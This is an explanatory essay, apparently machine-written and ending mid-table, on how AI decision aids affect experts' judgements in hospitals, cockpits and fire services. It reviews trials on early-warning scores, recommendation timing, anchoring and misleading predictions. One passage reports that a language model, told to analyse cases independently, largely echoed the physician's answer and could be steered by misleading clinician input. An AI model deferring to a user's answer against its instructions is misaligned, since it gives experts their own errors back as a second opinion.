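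Normal blood oxygen readings can mislead. A nurse may keep turning up a patient's oxygen supply to hold the level steady, so the chart shows normal readings while the patient is getting worse. Nurses often add a comment about blood oxygen to alert the physician, and the model treats frequent comments as a warning.

Every hour, CONCERN turns the previous 24 hours of records into a green, yellow or red icon beside the patient's name. All the nurses and prescribers on the team can see the icon and click on it to see which patterns produced the score. A nurse who has been checking the patient every two hours may learn little from a red icon, but the physician could learn a lot because they may not have read the nurse's comments.

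The developers say that CONCERN detects deterioration 42 hours earlier than other warning systems, a figure from the 2021 study, which used past records. In that study, a red score predicted an event 48 hours later about as well as a high reading on either of two standard scores did 6 hours ahead. The events included unplanned transfers to intensive care and calls for a rapid response team, both of which depend on staff decisions. Since a worried nurse can call the team, the model was partly predicting how nurses would act on their own worries. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* presents the earlier detection as a finding of the later clinical trial, but the trial's preprint attributes it to the 2021 study.

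### The CONCERN trial

In *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) tested whether the icon helped patients. They randomly assigned 74 units in four American hospitals, half to show the icon and half to carry on as usual. The analysis covered 60,893 hospital stays between October 2020 and October 2022.

The researchers counted 181 deaths in the CONCERN group and 265 in the smaller comparison group. After statistical adjustment, the risk of dying in hospital was 35.6% lower with CONCERN (95% confidence interval 22% to 47%). NEJM Journal Watch, a digest of medical research, puts the death rates at 0.55% and 0.95%, a difference of one death for every 250 patients. Patients with CONCERN were also 7.5% less likely to develop sepsis, and their stays were about 9% shorter. They were 25% more likely to have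 an unplanned transfer to intensive care. This may be how the system saved lives, if staff moved patients while there was still time to help them.

The trial's analysis followed each patient only until the first serious event, so a patient who went to intensive care and died there a week later counted as a transfer and not as a death. CONCERN increased transfers, so it could have moved some deaths out of the death count without preventing them.

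Going by the raw numbers, this can't easily explain the whole effect. At the comparison group's rates, the CONCERN group would have had about 314 deaths and 447 transfers to intensive care, but it had 181 deaths and 505 transfers. That is about 133 fewer deaths and 58 more transfers. Even if all 58 extra patients had died later, more than half of the difference in deaths would remain. This check is rough, because it ignores the adjustments and assumes that the same kinds of patient went to intensive care in both groups. Comparing all hospital deaths, including those after a transfer, would be more convincing.

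Other weaknesses are harder to quantify. Staff knew which units had the icon. Many patients received care in both groups because they moved between units, and the researchers assigned each event to the unit where the patient had spent most of that 12-hour shift. The trial ran during the COVID-19 pandemic, at two health systems in the north-eastern United States. A fall of more than a third in deaths is also surprisingly large for a coloured icon that didn't require anybody to do anything, and the trial needs to be repeated elsewhere.

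The trial also provides little evidence about the first minutes of an emergency. CONCERN needs a day of a nurse's behaviour to detect a change in it, and the icon appeared only after a patient had been in hospital for 24 hours. The trial's registration, reproduced by Veeva, excluded emergency departments.

The model's dependence on nurses' habits could cause problems later. Nurses who know that extra entries turn the icon red may make more entries to get a physician's attention, or fewer to avoid a fuss. The researchers had planned for this by allowing updates to the model every three months, but an interim check found no need for one. A hospital that introduced automatic monitors, or software that wrote the nurses' notes, might remove the signal, and the model's output would then indicate that no nurse was worried.

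### Alerts based on vital signs

Most warning systems use the patient's measurements instead. The largest randomised test of such an alert for sepsis on ordinary wards, the SCREEN trial, is hard to compare with CONCERN but makes a useful contrast. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial, which included 60,055 patients at five hospitals in Saudi Arabia. The alert used qSOFA, one of the scores that had an AUC of only 0.67 in the emergency department. It appeared when a patient met two of the three qSOFA criteria, which concern breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state.

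At first, the alerts ran on all the wards but were hidden from staff. Then, in random order, groups of five wards began showing them to nurses and physicians. After an alert, staff who could see it were about twice as likely to order intravenous fluids and 30% more likely to test for lactate, a sign of poor circulation. The adjusted risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower when staff could see the alerts.

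Without adjustment, the death rate was no lower with visible alerts (3.2%) than without them (3.1%), according to Critical Care Reviews, a website that appraises trials. Because every ward switched from silent to visible alerts, patients with visible alerts tended to come later, when the pandemic had changed who was in hospital. Nearly 12% of them had COVID-19 on admission, compared with about 5% of the others. Adjusting for calendar time is therefore right, but the finding of a benefit depends on doing it correctly. The patients with visible alerts also had more emergency calls for cardiac arrest, more new kidney dialysis and more infections with *Clostridioides difficile*, a bowel bacterium that often follows antibiotic treatment.

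The gap between CONCERN's 35.6% and SCREEN's 15% doesn't show that nurses' worry is more useful than vital signs. The trials counted deaths differently, took place in different countries and enrolled patients with very different risks. Staff in SCREEN also had instructions for responding to an alert, while staff in CONCERN followed existing procedures. Only a trial that randomly assigned wards to one system or the other could show which works better.

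If SCREEN's benefit is real, an aid can help even when it is much worse than an expert at the same judgement. The emergency physicians who outperformed qSOFA were standing beside critically ill patients. On a ward at night, the physician may be asleep or on another floor. There is then no expert intuition to rely on, but a crude alert can still bring somebody to the patient.

### Deciding how far to trust intuition in a given task

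A hospital or fire service can turn these conditions into a procedure. A hospital could apply it, for example, to a nurse's judgement that a ward patient will need intensive care within a day.

1. **Define the task narrowly.** "Will this patient need intensive care by tomorrow?" is a task, and "nursing" isn't. The same nurse may be good at this question and poor at predicting who will return to hospital within a month.
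2. **Look for valid cues.** Fit a formula to past cases. If it predicts well, the cues exist. If it doesn't, ask what nurses notice that the records omit before giving up on the task.
3. **Count the feedback, not the years.** Find out how many times the nurse has made this judgement and then learned what happened, and how soon. Someone who always hands patients over before the outcome may have had very little practice in the relevant sense.
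4. **Check whether the judgement affects the outcome.** A worried nurse may cause the transfer that seems to prove the worry right. Include outcomes that the nurse doesn't control, such as cardiac arrests, and look for cases in which nobody acted on the worry.
5. **Score the judgement in advance.** Have nurses mark a number from 0 to 100 before anyone knows the outcome, and compare the marks with what happens and with the aid's predictions for the same patients. Continue until there are enough bad outcomes to tell the two apart, which will take far more than 13.
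6. **Set the level of trust from the scores.** If the nurses do better, their judgement should normally prevail over the aid's. If the aid does better, a nurse who wants to depart from it should be able to point to something it can't detect, such as the patient's colour. If neither does better than guessing, the hospital should ignore how certain either one seems and plan for both outcomes.

Nobody can run this procedure during an emergency, and for rare events there may never be enough cases. An expert then has to weigh the harm that each kind of error would cause. If the lieutenant had left the house on a false hunch, the fire would have destroyed more of it, but if he had ignored a correct one, he and his crew would have gone through the floor. Because the second error was so much worse, he didn't need to think the hunch was likely to be right before acting on it.

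## Whether to give experts recommendations or information

A hospital that knows how far to trust its physicians on a task still has to decide whether the program should recommend a treatment or present the facts and leave the choice to the physician. Supporters of the sensemaking standard expect experts to decide better with the facts than with a recommendation.

Very few researchers have tested whether to give recommendations or information to experts under time pressure. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people follow AI advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Twenty of the studies used novices.

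### Two minutes with an injured child

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the few experiments with experts. When a badly injured child reaches an American trauma centre, the team leader usually stands at the foot of the bed and listens to the ambulance crew and then the examining doctor report their findings. The leader's decisions include whether the child needs a blood transfusion and whether a neurosurgeon needs to intervene.

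The researchers first asked physicians at Children's National Hospital in Washington what they would want from an aid. Of the 19 who answered, 17 wanted it to recommend treatments and 15 wanted to see the patient information it used. Only three cared about figures on its performance. In later interviews, one physician complained that a label such as "medium risk" didn't make clear whether the program was recommending treatment.

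The researchers then turned 12 of the hospital's past cases into short exercises, choosing cases whose risk was close to the borderline according to a statistical model. Thirty-five surgeons, physicians and other providers from six hospital systems took part online. For each case, they heard a spoken report of about a minute and a half and then had 30 more seconds on a countdown.

Each participant handled three cases with no aid. In three others, a display listed findings as the voice reported them and marked abnormal values and worsening vital signs. In the remaining six, the same display also showed a risk estimate and a recommendation for each of the two treatments once the report ended. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves so that each participant received nine right ones and three wrong ones. Participants knew that the system could make mistakes but not how often.

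The researchers discarded one participant's answers because of technical trouble, which left 816 decisions.

| Comparison | Odds ratio for a correct decision | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Information against no aid | 1.26 | 0.79 to 1.98 |
| Information and recommendations against no aid | 1.80 | 1.21 to 2.70 |
| Information and recommendations against information | 1.44 | 0.96 to 2.14 |

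An odds ratio compares the odds of being right under two conditions. Without an aid, providers were right about 56% of the time, which is odds of 1.27 to 1. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 1.80 gives 2.29 to 1, or about 70%. The actual figure was nearer 65%, because the odds ratios adjust for differences between cases and between medical specialties.

Information with recommendations therefore beat no aid, even though a quarter of the recommendations were wrong. Neither kind of aid made people slower.

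### What the trauma experiment leaves open

The experiment doesn't show that recommendations are better than information. When Mastrianni and colleagues compared the two displays directly, the confidence interval ran from slightly lower odds to more than double. Participants made half as many decisions with the information display (204) as with the one that added recommendations (408), so the experiment was less likely to detect a benefit from information alone. Nobody received recommendations without the information, so the experiment didn't test how well recommendations alone would work.

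It isn't even clear that the recommendations caused the improvement. In 134 of the 408 decisions, about a third, the provider had answered and moved on to the next case before the recommendation appeared. Many others had answered and were still on the page. The researchers reported how often people were right according to when they settled on their final answer:

| | Answered during the report | Answered after the report |
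|---|---|---|
| No aid | 56% | 55% |
| Information | 55% | 65% |
| Information and recommendations | 64% | 68% |

The two displays were identical during the report, but people who settled on an answer at that stage were right 64% of the time in the cases with recommendations and 55% of the time in the cases with information alone. Part of this gap is an artefact. Someone who gave a wrong answer early and corrected it after seeing the recommendation is counted in the right-hand column, which raises the accuracy shown in the left-hand one. Judging by the number of people who switched, this accounts for about three of the nine percentage points. The rest could be chance, or providers may have listened more carefully when they expected a recommendation to compare with their own answer.

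The recommendations also changed few minds. Participants switched from a wrong answer to a right one after a correct recommendation only 15 times, in less than 4% of the decisions in those cases, while the improvement over no aid was about nine points. The researchers found no reliable difference in accuracy between cases with correct and incorrect recommendations. That is reassuring about over-reliance, but if the recommendations caused the improvement, accuracy would probably have been higher when they were correct.

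The most useful finding may be that participants made about half of their decisions after hearing the ambulance report and the first vital signs, before the doctor's examination. They later changed only 11% of their answers. A program that waits for the full examination gives better advice, but many team leaders have decided by then. Earlier advice is based on less information but is more likely to influence the decision. The timing could matter more in a real trauma room than it did in this study, because an early decision to transfuse sets several people to work.

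Eighteen participants said they had considered the recommendations, and several said that a conflicting one made them stop and think. Twelve ignored the recommendations. One surgeon pointed out that many of these decisions depend on values, and didn't know whose recommendations the system had learned from. Hardly anyone worried about the information display, which a surgical resident called "pretty objective". That confidence is a little misplaced, since a display can also mislead by marking some findings as abnormal and leaving out tests that nobody has done yet.

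Sixteen of the 35 participants were surgical residents with only four years' experience on average. For neurosurgery, the researchers also treated the hospital's actual decisions as the correct answers, so an aid that improved on those decisions would have scored lower.

### Pilots with hints, recommendations or both

The pilot study by Zhang and colleagues did separate recommendations from other kinds of help. They put 32 professional pilots in a flight simulator and gave eight pilots each of four versions of an aid for choosing where to land:

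- The plain version was a table of nearby airports with their runways, weather and distance, and pilots could open it only once the emergency began.
- The recommendation version added up to three suggested airports to this table.
- The hint version was available throughout the flight and highlighted possible problems in yellow or red, but suggested nothing.
- The combined version gave hints during normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

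The recommendations came from a scoring formula that the researchers had tuned by hand.

Every pilot flew the same three flights in the same order. On the first, from Geneva to London, an engine failed during the climb. On the second, from Tenerife to Munich, a passenger had a heart attack over the sea. The third was the Hamburg closure, in which the program recommended Hanover without allowing for traffic.

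| Version | Time saved after the engine failure, compared with the plain table | Pilots who chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Plain table | – | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 85 seconds | 6 of 8 |
| Hints | 99 seconds | 4 of 8 |
| Hints, then recommendations | 119 seconds | 3 of 8 |

The recommendations made pilots more likely to overlook the traffic. Only the recommendation version differed significantly from the plain table, but with eight pilots in each group, the study is too small to rank the three AI versions, and the gap between six pilots and three could easily be chance. The two pilots in the recommendation group who thought of the traffic had both ignored the recommendations and worked out their own options.

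Hints also caused problems. The program marked slightly wet runways in red, including Berlin's, although pilots considered the braking conditions acceptable. Pilots with the plain table barely mentioned the wet runways, but some of those with hints began to favour Hanover over Berlin, and one explained that red "doesn't look so good". A highlight implies a judgement about what matters, and people can over-rely on it much as they over-rely on a recommendation.

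Pilots with recommendations were no faster than pilots with hints, apparently because they had to check what the program suggested. Zhang and colleagues had expected recommendations to save time but lead to more mistakes. The heart attack scenario is the clearest example. Almost everyone chose Casablanca, with or without AI. Pilots who had used the hints in normal flight had often already picked it as the place to go in an emergency. When the combined version then recommended Casablanca, it confirmed their plan, and they decided 82 seconds sooner on average than pilots who had only the recommendation. Neither that difference nor the 85 seconds in the table quite reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance.

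Preparing helped only when the emergency was the kind pilots had prepared for. After the engine failure, they spent several minutes securing the engine before they could think about airports. By then the aircraft had moved, and they had to work out their position again. The Hamburg closure upset their plans because they had been keeping track of places to land quickly, but now had plenty of time and needed an airport that was convenient for the passengers. In both cases, pilots tended to go back to the program's suggestions and reason from those.

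Pilots disagreed about recommendations almost as much as the trauma providers did. Seventeen liked or asked for them, and eleven rejected them or found them unhelpful. All accepted the highlights in principle. But 30 of the 32 said the most valuable thing was having so much information in one place, which the plain table also provided and which doesn't require AI.

The simulator had one pilot, whereas an airliner has two. A second pilot might have mentioned the traffic, or might have agreed with what the screen showed.

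### Ten seconds on the clock

Both experiments put experts under some time pressure, but neither varied it while keeping the task the same. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) did so in *Stuck on Suggestions*. They asked 28 pathology experts, more than half with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue image. Laboratories need this figure to know whether a genetic test on the sample will be reliable. Pathologists usually estimate it by eye and often disagree.

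Each participant estimated 20 images alone and then, at least two weeks later, the same images with a real program's estimate on the screen. Half of the images in each round had a ten-second countdown. The program was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the others.

The researchers measured reliance as the share of the distance that a participant moved towards the program:

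reliance = |F − I| / (|F − A| + |F − I|)

I is the participant's initial estimate, A is the program's advice and F is the final estimate. If a pathologist's initial estimate is 40%, the program's advice is 60% and the pathologist's final estimate is 50%, reliance is 10 / (10 + 10), or 0.5. A score of 0 means the participant ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely.

Average reliance was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a small but statistically significant difference. If the pathologist first estimated 40% and the advice was 60%, the final estimate would be 49.6% without the countdown and 50.8% with it.

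Even this may overstate the effect, because the measure counts any change as reliance. A pathologist who moves from 40% to 30%, away from the program's 60%, scores 10 / (30 + 10), or 0.25. People also give somewhat different estimates of the same image two weeks apart, with or without advice. The countdown made unaided estimates less accurate. If it also made them more erratic, the score would rise even if nobody paid more attention to the program. The researchers also fitted a regression, in which the weight of the program's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48 under time pressure while the weight of the participant's own fell from 0.57 to 0.50. This also suggests greater reliance on the program, but a noisy first estimate poorly predicts what the pathologist would say on a second look, so the regression shifts some of its weight to the program's estimate.

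The program reduced the average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But the laboratory often needs to know whether the sample is above or below a threshold, here 25%. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates (7%), a participant followed the program from the correct side of the threshold to the wrong one. In 29, the program corrected an error. So participants' changes of mind did slightly more harm than good at the threshold, even though their average error fell. The harmful changes were equally common with and without the countdown, at 19 each. The resulting estimates were further from the truth with the countdown, but with so few cases that could be chance.

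More experienced participants relied less on the program. Reliance fell by 0.06 for each step up in experience, so someone with over 15 years in the field would score about 0.18 lower on reliance than someone with under five. That difference is three times the effect of the countdown. Relying less on the program helped participants when it was wrong and hurt them when it was right.

### Why it matters which came first

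Rosbach and colleagues interpret their results as anchoring, the same tendency that made people's guesses about German cars depend on the first price they heard. Someone who sees 60% on the screen starts there and usually adjusts too little. Adjusting takes effort and time, so a countdown should leave people closer to their starting point.

But an expert who has already reached a view may anchor on that view instead of the program's advice, and time pressure should then make the expert less likely to accept the advice. This would explain why, as Rosbach and colleagues note, some experiments have found that time pressure increases reliance on automation and others that it reduces it.

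Mastrianni and colleagues summarise two earlier experiments, with people who weren't experts, that fit this explanation. Rastogi and colleagues showed participants an AI prediction of a student's performance at the start of each task. With more time, participants moved further away from predictions that were wrong. Cao and colleagues had participants make their own decision first, in tasks such as estimating how many objects were in a picture. More time made them more willing to give up their own answer and accept the AI's. In both experiments, hurried people stayed close to the answer they had seen or given first.

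Swaroop and colleagues compared showing people a recommendation before and after they decided, in a task about choosing medication. Under time pressure, participants who saw the recommendation first were faster and about equally accurate. That favours giving advice first when time is very short. The result may not apply to experts, whose first ideas are much better than those of Swaroop's participants, so they have more to lose if the advice displaces those ideas.

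A countdown on a web page is also a mild form of pressure. *From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated heart emergency in which high stress did not impair paramedics' performance of well-rehearsed checklist steps, but did worsen their communication and their memory of the case. If that is typical, these experiments may understate how much a display that keeps case details in view helps people under high stress, because a pathologist at a desk has little to remember.

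### Asking for a first judgement

One remedy for anchoring on a machine's advice is to hide the advice until the expert has answered, which human factors researchers call a cognitive forcing strategy. One of Zhang's pilots compared this to a good captain asking for the first officer's view before giving their own, because a first officer who hears which airport the captain prefers will probably just agree.

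According to the studies that Mastrianni and colleagues cite, forcing a first judgement makes people accept less advice, whether it is right or wrong, and users find such systems less useful. Whether this improves decisions therefore depends on how good the aid is. Suppose that an expert choosing between two treatments is right 70% of the time and an aid 80%, that their mistakes are independent, and that the expert accepts a fixed share, a, of the advice that conflicts with his or her own view. The expert's final accuracy is

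0.56 + 0.14(1 − a) + 0.24a = 0.70 + 0.10a

In the formula, 0.56 is how often both are right, 0.14 is how often only the expert is right, and 0.24 is how often only the aid is right. If forcing a first judgement lowers a from 0.8 to 0.6, accuracy falls from 78% to 76%. With an aid that is right only 60% of the time, the formula becomes 0.70 − 0.10a, and the same change raises accuracy from 62% to 64%. Forcing a first judgement therefore protects against a poor aid but lowers accuracy with a good one.

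The calculation changes if making a first judgement helps people tell good advice from bad. Some physicians can partly do this. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. They first answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with extracts from the medical literature, and could then change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They adopted the model's answer 64% of the time when they had been wrong and the model was right, but gave up their own answer only 35% of the time when they had been right and the model was wrong.

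That protection mostly disappeared when the literature seemed to support the model. When physicians had been right and the model wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they saw no support for the model in its sources, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought a source supported it. The study doesn't prove that the sources changed their minds, because the physicians judged the sources themselves, and those already wavering may have read them more generously. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that giving experts information is safer than giving them a recommendation. Extracts chosen to support an answer act as part of the recommendation. The naval display at least showed officers evidence both for and against a threat.

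### The order of opinions in diagnosis

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) randomised 70 American physicians to see a language model's opinion either before or after giving their own. The model was a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 instructed to compare its reasoning with the physician's and criticise both. Graders scored each physician's diagnoses, evidence and proposed next steps on written cases.

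| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with ordinary reference sources | 75% |
| Physician first, then the model | 82% |
| Model first | 85% |
| Model alone | 87% |

The order made no significant difference to the total score. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would affect a patient, physicians who saw the model's opinion first scored about nine points higher than those who saw it second. They were also about a minute faster per case, though this difference was significant only after the researchers excluded six physicians who hadn't followed the instructions.

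These results favour giving the advice first, as one would expect when the model outscored the physicians. Physicians who answered first had the protection of an independent judgement, but those judgements mostly scored lower. After seeing the model's opinion, they improved their diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and made them worse in 12.

The 75% comes from the first answers of the physicians who then consulted the model. Some of their later improvement may come from taking a second look at the case, which the trial didn't test separately. The physicians also spent more than ten minutes on each case, so this is evidence about careful diagnosis, not emergencies. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of AI second opinions in medicine, describes another trial in which GPT-4 improved physicians' decisions about patient care but made the physicians slower.

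Everett and colleagues also found that the model anchored on the physician's answer, even though they had told it to analyse each case independently before considering that answer. When the physician went first and pasted an answer into the conversation, the model's supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of the cases they sampled. When the model went first, its list included all three diagnoses that another physician had given for the same case 3% of the time. An expert who shares their answer before getting the model's second opinion may therefore get much of their own answer back.

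Newer models have the same weakness. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 90% after reading an expert's input, while another configuration of it scored between 60% and 77% after reading misleading input. A developer can avoid the problem by having the model finish its analysis before it receives the expert's answer, which is much more reliable than telling it to ignore what it has just read.

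### Choosing the help for the situation

These experiments are too small and too different from one another to support firm rules, but they do suggest some sensible defaults.

If an expert has only seconds and recognises the situation, a recommendation will often arrive after the decision. The most useful help then comes earlier, such as the building records a fire crew could read on the way to a fire, or the hints that let pilots settle on Casablanca before anyone fell ill. An alarm can still help in the last seconds, but the expert usually already has a view by then. If experts behave like Cao's hurried participants, the lieutenant in the house fire would have been inclined to dismiss a bare "leave now", and more likely to accept an alarm that also gave him something to check.

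When experts have a few minutes and the facts arrive one at a time, it makes sense to display the facts from the beginning and add a recommendation once the program has enough information. The trauma display did this, and the combination was the only version that clearly beat having no aid. It might do better if it also showed what information was missing. Mastrianni and colleagues suggest that an aid could estimate how likely a scan is to change the recommendation, how long the scan will take and how the patient may change in the meantime. These estimates would help a team leader who is about to commit to surgery decide whether to wait for the scan.

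When all the information is available at once, as in a tissue image or a finished case file, the program can have its answer ready before the expert looks. The designer can then choose whether to show that answer before or after the expert makes a judgement. If trials show that the program is clearly better than the expert at this exact task, showing its answer first is faster and probably more accurate. If the two are about equally good, or nobody knows which is better, getting a quick judgement from the expert first is a safeguard that takes little time. A pathologist can give one in ten seconds, a delay that most laboratories could accept but a trauma team might not.

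Recommendations are also more useful to an expert who is stuck. In the Hamburg scenario, three pilots looked at airports of their own choosing, found none they liked and fell back on one that the program had suggested. A fire commander who falls silent at an unfamiliar fire may also be stuck, and a list of facts won't necessarily give them an idea. For an expert who already has a plan, a recommendation is useful mainly because it might differ from that plan. A program could therefore show its recommendation only when it differs, which would save the expert from reading a lot of confirmations. But people would soon take the lack of a recommendation as approval, even in situations that the program can't assess.

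A sudden change can make any kind of help out of date. In Zhang's study, pilots who had been dealing with a failed engine returned to a map that no longer matched the one in their heads, and that was when they relied on the program most. After such an interruption, a designer could have the display first show what has changed since the pilot last looked, and hold back its recommendation for the few seconds it takes to read that.

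## Wrong advice, unfamiliar situations and fading skill

Even well-timed recommendations will sometimes be wrong, and an aid's average accuracy doesn't show how much damage its mistakes will do. Suppose a program gives firefighters the right advice at 95% of fires. Its mistakes hardly matter if they come at ordinary fires, where any officer would spot them, but people may die if they come at the strangest fires and the officers believe them.

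### Nurses and misleading predictions

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University studied how wrong AI predictions affect the people who receive them. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes how 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive care cases and rated how concerned they were about each patient. Participants saw an AI program's percentage estimate of how likely the patient was to need emergency care, notes from the program highlighting relevant data, both, or neither, depending on the case.

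Participants did well if they were more concerned about the patients who really needed emergency care than about the others. Compared with working without AI, they did 53% to 67% better when the AI's predictions were most accurate and 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading.

These percentages are relative to how well participants told emergencies from other patients without AI. Suppose their average concern without AI was 7 for emergencies and 4 for other patients, a gap of 3 points. An improvement of 60% would widen the gap to 4.8 points. A loss of 100% would close it, and a loss of 120% would reverse it, so that participants worried slightly more about the other patients than about the emergencies.

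An average could hide this. Suppose the predictions were at their best for 90% of patients and at their worst for the other 10%. Based on the midpoint of each range, nurses would do about 43% better overall, but they would be unable to pick out the emergencies among that 10%.

Participants without AI easily got some cases right that the program got wrong, and the program did better on others, so the two together might have made up for each other's weaknesses. But the program's misleading predictions led participants who saw them to misjudge the easy cases too. The researchers' later analyses suggest that participants couldn't reliably tell right predictions from wrong ones. The researchers don't think participants had stopped trying.

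The notes didn't help them do so. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that the screen always showed the patient's vital signs and laboratory results, and that performance collapsed even when the highlighted data didn't support the prediction. Rayo said that the solid red bar showing the prediction overwhelmed any effect the notes had. This is awkward for the sensemaking standard, because the participants had the evidence against the prediction in front of them. But the study tested explanations next to a verdict, which differs from showing evidence without one. The notes alone moved people's judgements in the same directions as the predictions, but by less.

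Most of the participants were undergraduates, who have had little of the practice and feedback that people need to develop reliable intuition. They had less experience to weigh against a red bar than a veteran would, and 12 licensed nurses are too few to show how veterans respond. The trauma providers in Mastrianni's experiment were not reliably less accurate when the recommendation was wrong, perhaps because so many had already decided. Still, Morey and colleagues accounted for clinical experience and report that years of experience don't reliably predict who will recover from an AI's mistakes.

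### Testing the person and the aid together

Morey and colleagues propose Joint Activity Testing, in which people use the aid on a range of difficult cases, including some where it does well, some where it is mediocre and some where it fails. The researchers report how people performed in each group of cases, without merging the results into one score.

A joint test also judges an aid by results, but it measures something different from a clinical trial. The CONCERN trial compared deaths on wards with and without a coloured icon. It couldn't show whether a green icon ever led a physician to overlook a patient who was getting worse, because the larger number of patients who benefited would have hidden that case in the totals. A joint test could show whether such an error can happen, but not how often it would happen on a ward, because the researchers choose the cases. A hospital needs both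 kinds of result to decide whether the benefit is worth the risk.

The method also depends on somebody thinking of the right difficult cases. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) says that machine learning researchers mostly assume the data already exist, while safety engineers first specify what data they need and then study how much the environment varies. For the program on the lieutenant's helmet, safety engineers would list types of house, floor and fire, and check that the records include enough of each.

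Morey and colleagues warn against simply patching each failure that a test reveals, because the next failure will be one that nobody tested. They want evaluators to focus instead on whether people can notice an unexpected failure and recover from it. One of their early design principles is that a machine should show people how its model of the world is wrong, even when the machine has not detected the error. A thermal display that always shows the time of its last reading does a little of this, because the officer can see that the image is a minute old.

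### A route between two storms

Airline pilots had a similar problem with a much simpler program. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) gave 30 pilots a program for changing an aircraft's route in flight. Ten pilots sketched routes on a weather map, and the program calculated the time and fuel each route needed. Another ten could also ask for the shortest route within limits they set for turbulence and rain. For the last ten, the program suggested a route as soon as it detected a problem with the original one.

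On one flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, thunderstorms lay across the route. The program automatically suggested a route to the east, between two severe storms. This avoided all the turbulence and rain in the forecast, but the program treated the forecast as certain. Flying further west was the better choice because summer storms in Texas are notoriously volatile, and the two could have grown and merged.

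One of the ten sketching pilots chose the eastern route, compared with three of the ten who could ask for a route and four of the ten who received one automatically. Smith, McCoy and colleagues say in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning* that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan. With groups this small, a difference of four to one could easily be due to chance.

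The pilots' reasoning is more informative, because they thought aloud. Nine of the ten who received the suggestion automatically worked out routes in more than one direction, compared with five of the sketching pilots. But several of the ten drew a western route, saw that the forecast showed moderate turbulence on its last third, and rejected it for that reason alone. They noticed no other option, so they went back to the eastern route without asking what would happen if the forecast was wrong. One said afterwards that he preferred the western route. Layton and colleagues conclude that "overreliance" is too shallow a label, since telling such pilots to check the program's advice would have achieved nothing. They had checked it, but they tested the alternative more strictly than the suggestion.

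The suggestions also did some good. On another flight, four of the sketching pilots went south around a storm into a headwind, which took about eight minutes longer and used 3% more fuel. Three sketching pilots never looked at the winds. Nineteen of the 20 pilots who could get suggestions went north.

A record of successful flights like that one would have made the program look reliable. Comparing its reasoning with a pilot's would have exposed the flaw before anyone flew with it, because pilots consider how wrong a forecast might be. An advantage of the reasoning standard is that it can reveal a factor missing from a program's reasoning before that factor matters.

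The researchers repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers. Smith (1997), in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, concludes from both groups that a suggestion made early in a person's own evaluation can change how they see the situation, as well as which option they choose. Zhang and colleagues' recent study of pilots diverting from Hamburg is consistent with this. The pilots were under no time pressure and had been told that the program considered only what its table showed, but most of those who received only recommendations still overlooked the traffic.

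General training about AI may not be enough either. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, cites a trial in which physicians trained in AI literacy were still misled by a model's wrong advice. Layton and colleagues suggest instead that the program show the best route on each side of a storm, so that the pilot has to compare them. They admit that pilots might then fixate on those two routes and miss a better one.

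### Situations outside past experience

The pilots knew something about storms that the program didn't, but in an unfamiliar situation neither the expert nor the aid may know what matters. If the situation resembles nothing the expert has seen, as at the burning oil pumping station, the expert at least knows that help is needed. Mistaking the situation for a familiar one is more dangerous, because the expert then feels as confident as usual. The lieutenant in the house fire led his crew onto a floor directly above the fire because he thought he was fighting a kitchen fire.

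A trained model has a similar weakness. It has learned how cues and outcomes went together in its training data, and it applies those patterns to every case. If a new type of floor burns through in half the time, the model will keep giving the old estimate, in the same format and usually with the same apparent certainty. Sánchez describes a sepsis model that hospitals were already using when researchers tested it on outside data. Its AUC was only 0.63, where guessing gets 0.5, and routine use had not revealed the problem.

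Large language models may do better with some of these cases, because they are trained on accounts of far more situations than any one person has lived through. A model trained on reports of many tank fires might have given the commanders at the pumping station, on the first day, some of what they later learned from consultants. Someone would still have to test whether it could identify the situation from what a tired commander said over the radio.

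### When two opinions are worth little more than one

A second opinion is valuable only if it is likely to be right when the first is wrong. Suppose that an officer and an aid each make the wrong decision at 10% of 10,000 fires where the only question is whether to stay or leave. If p is that 10% and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes, the chance that both are wrong at the same fire is

p² + ρ·p(1 − p)

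| Correlation between mistakes | Fires where both are wrong | Officer's 1,000 mistakes that the aid disagrees with | Chance that both are wrong when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 900 | 1.2% |
| 0.25 | 325 | 675 | 3.8% |
| 0.5 | 550 | 450 | 6.0% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 10% |

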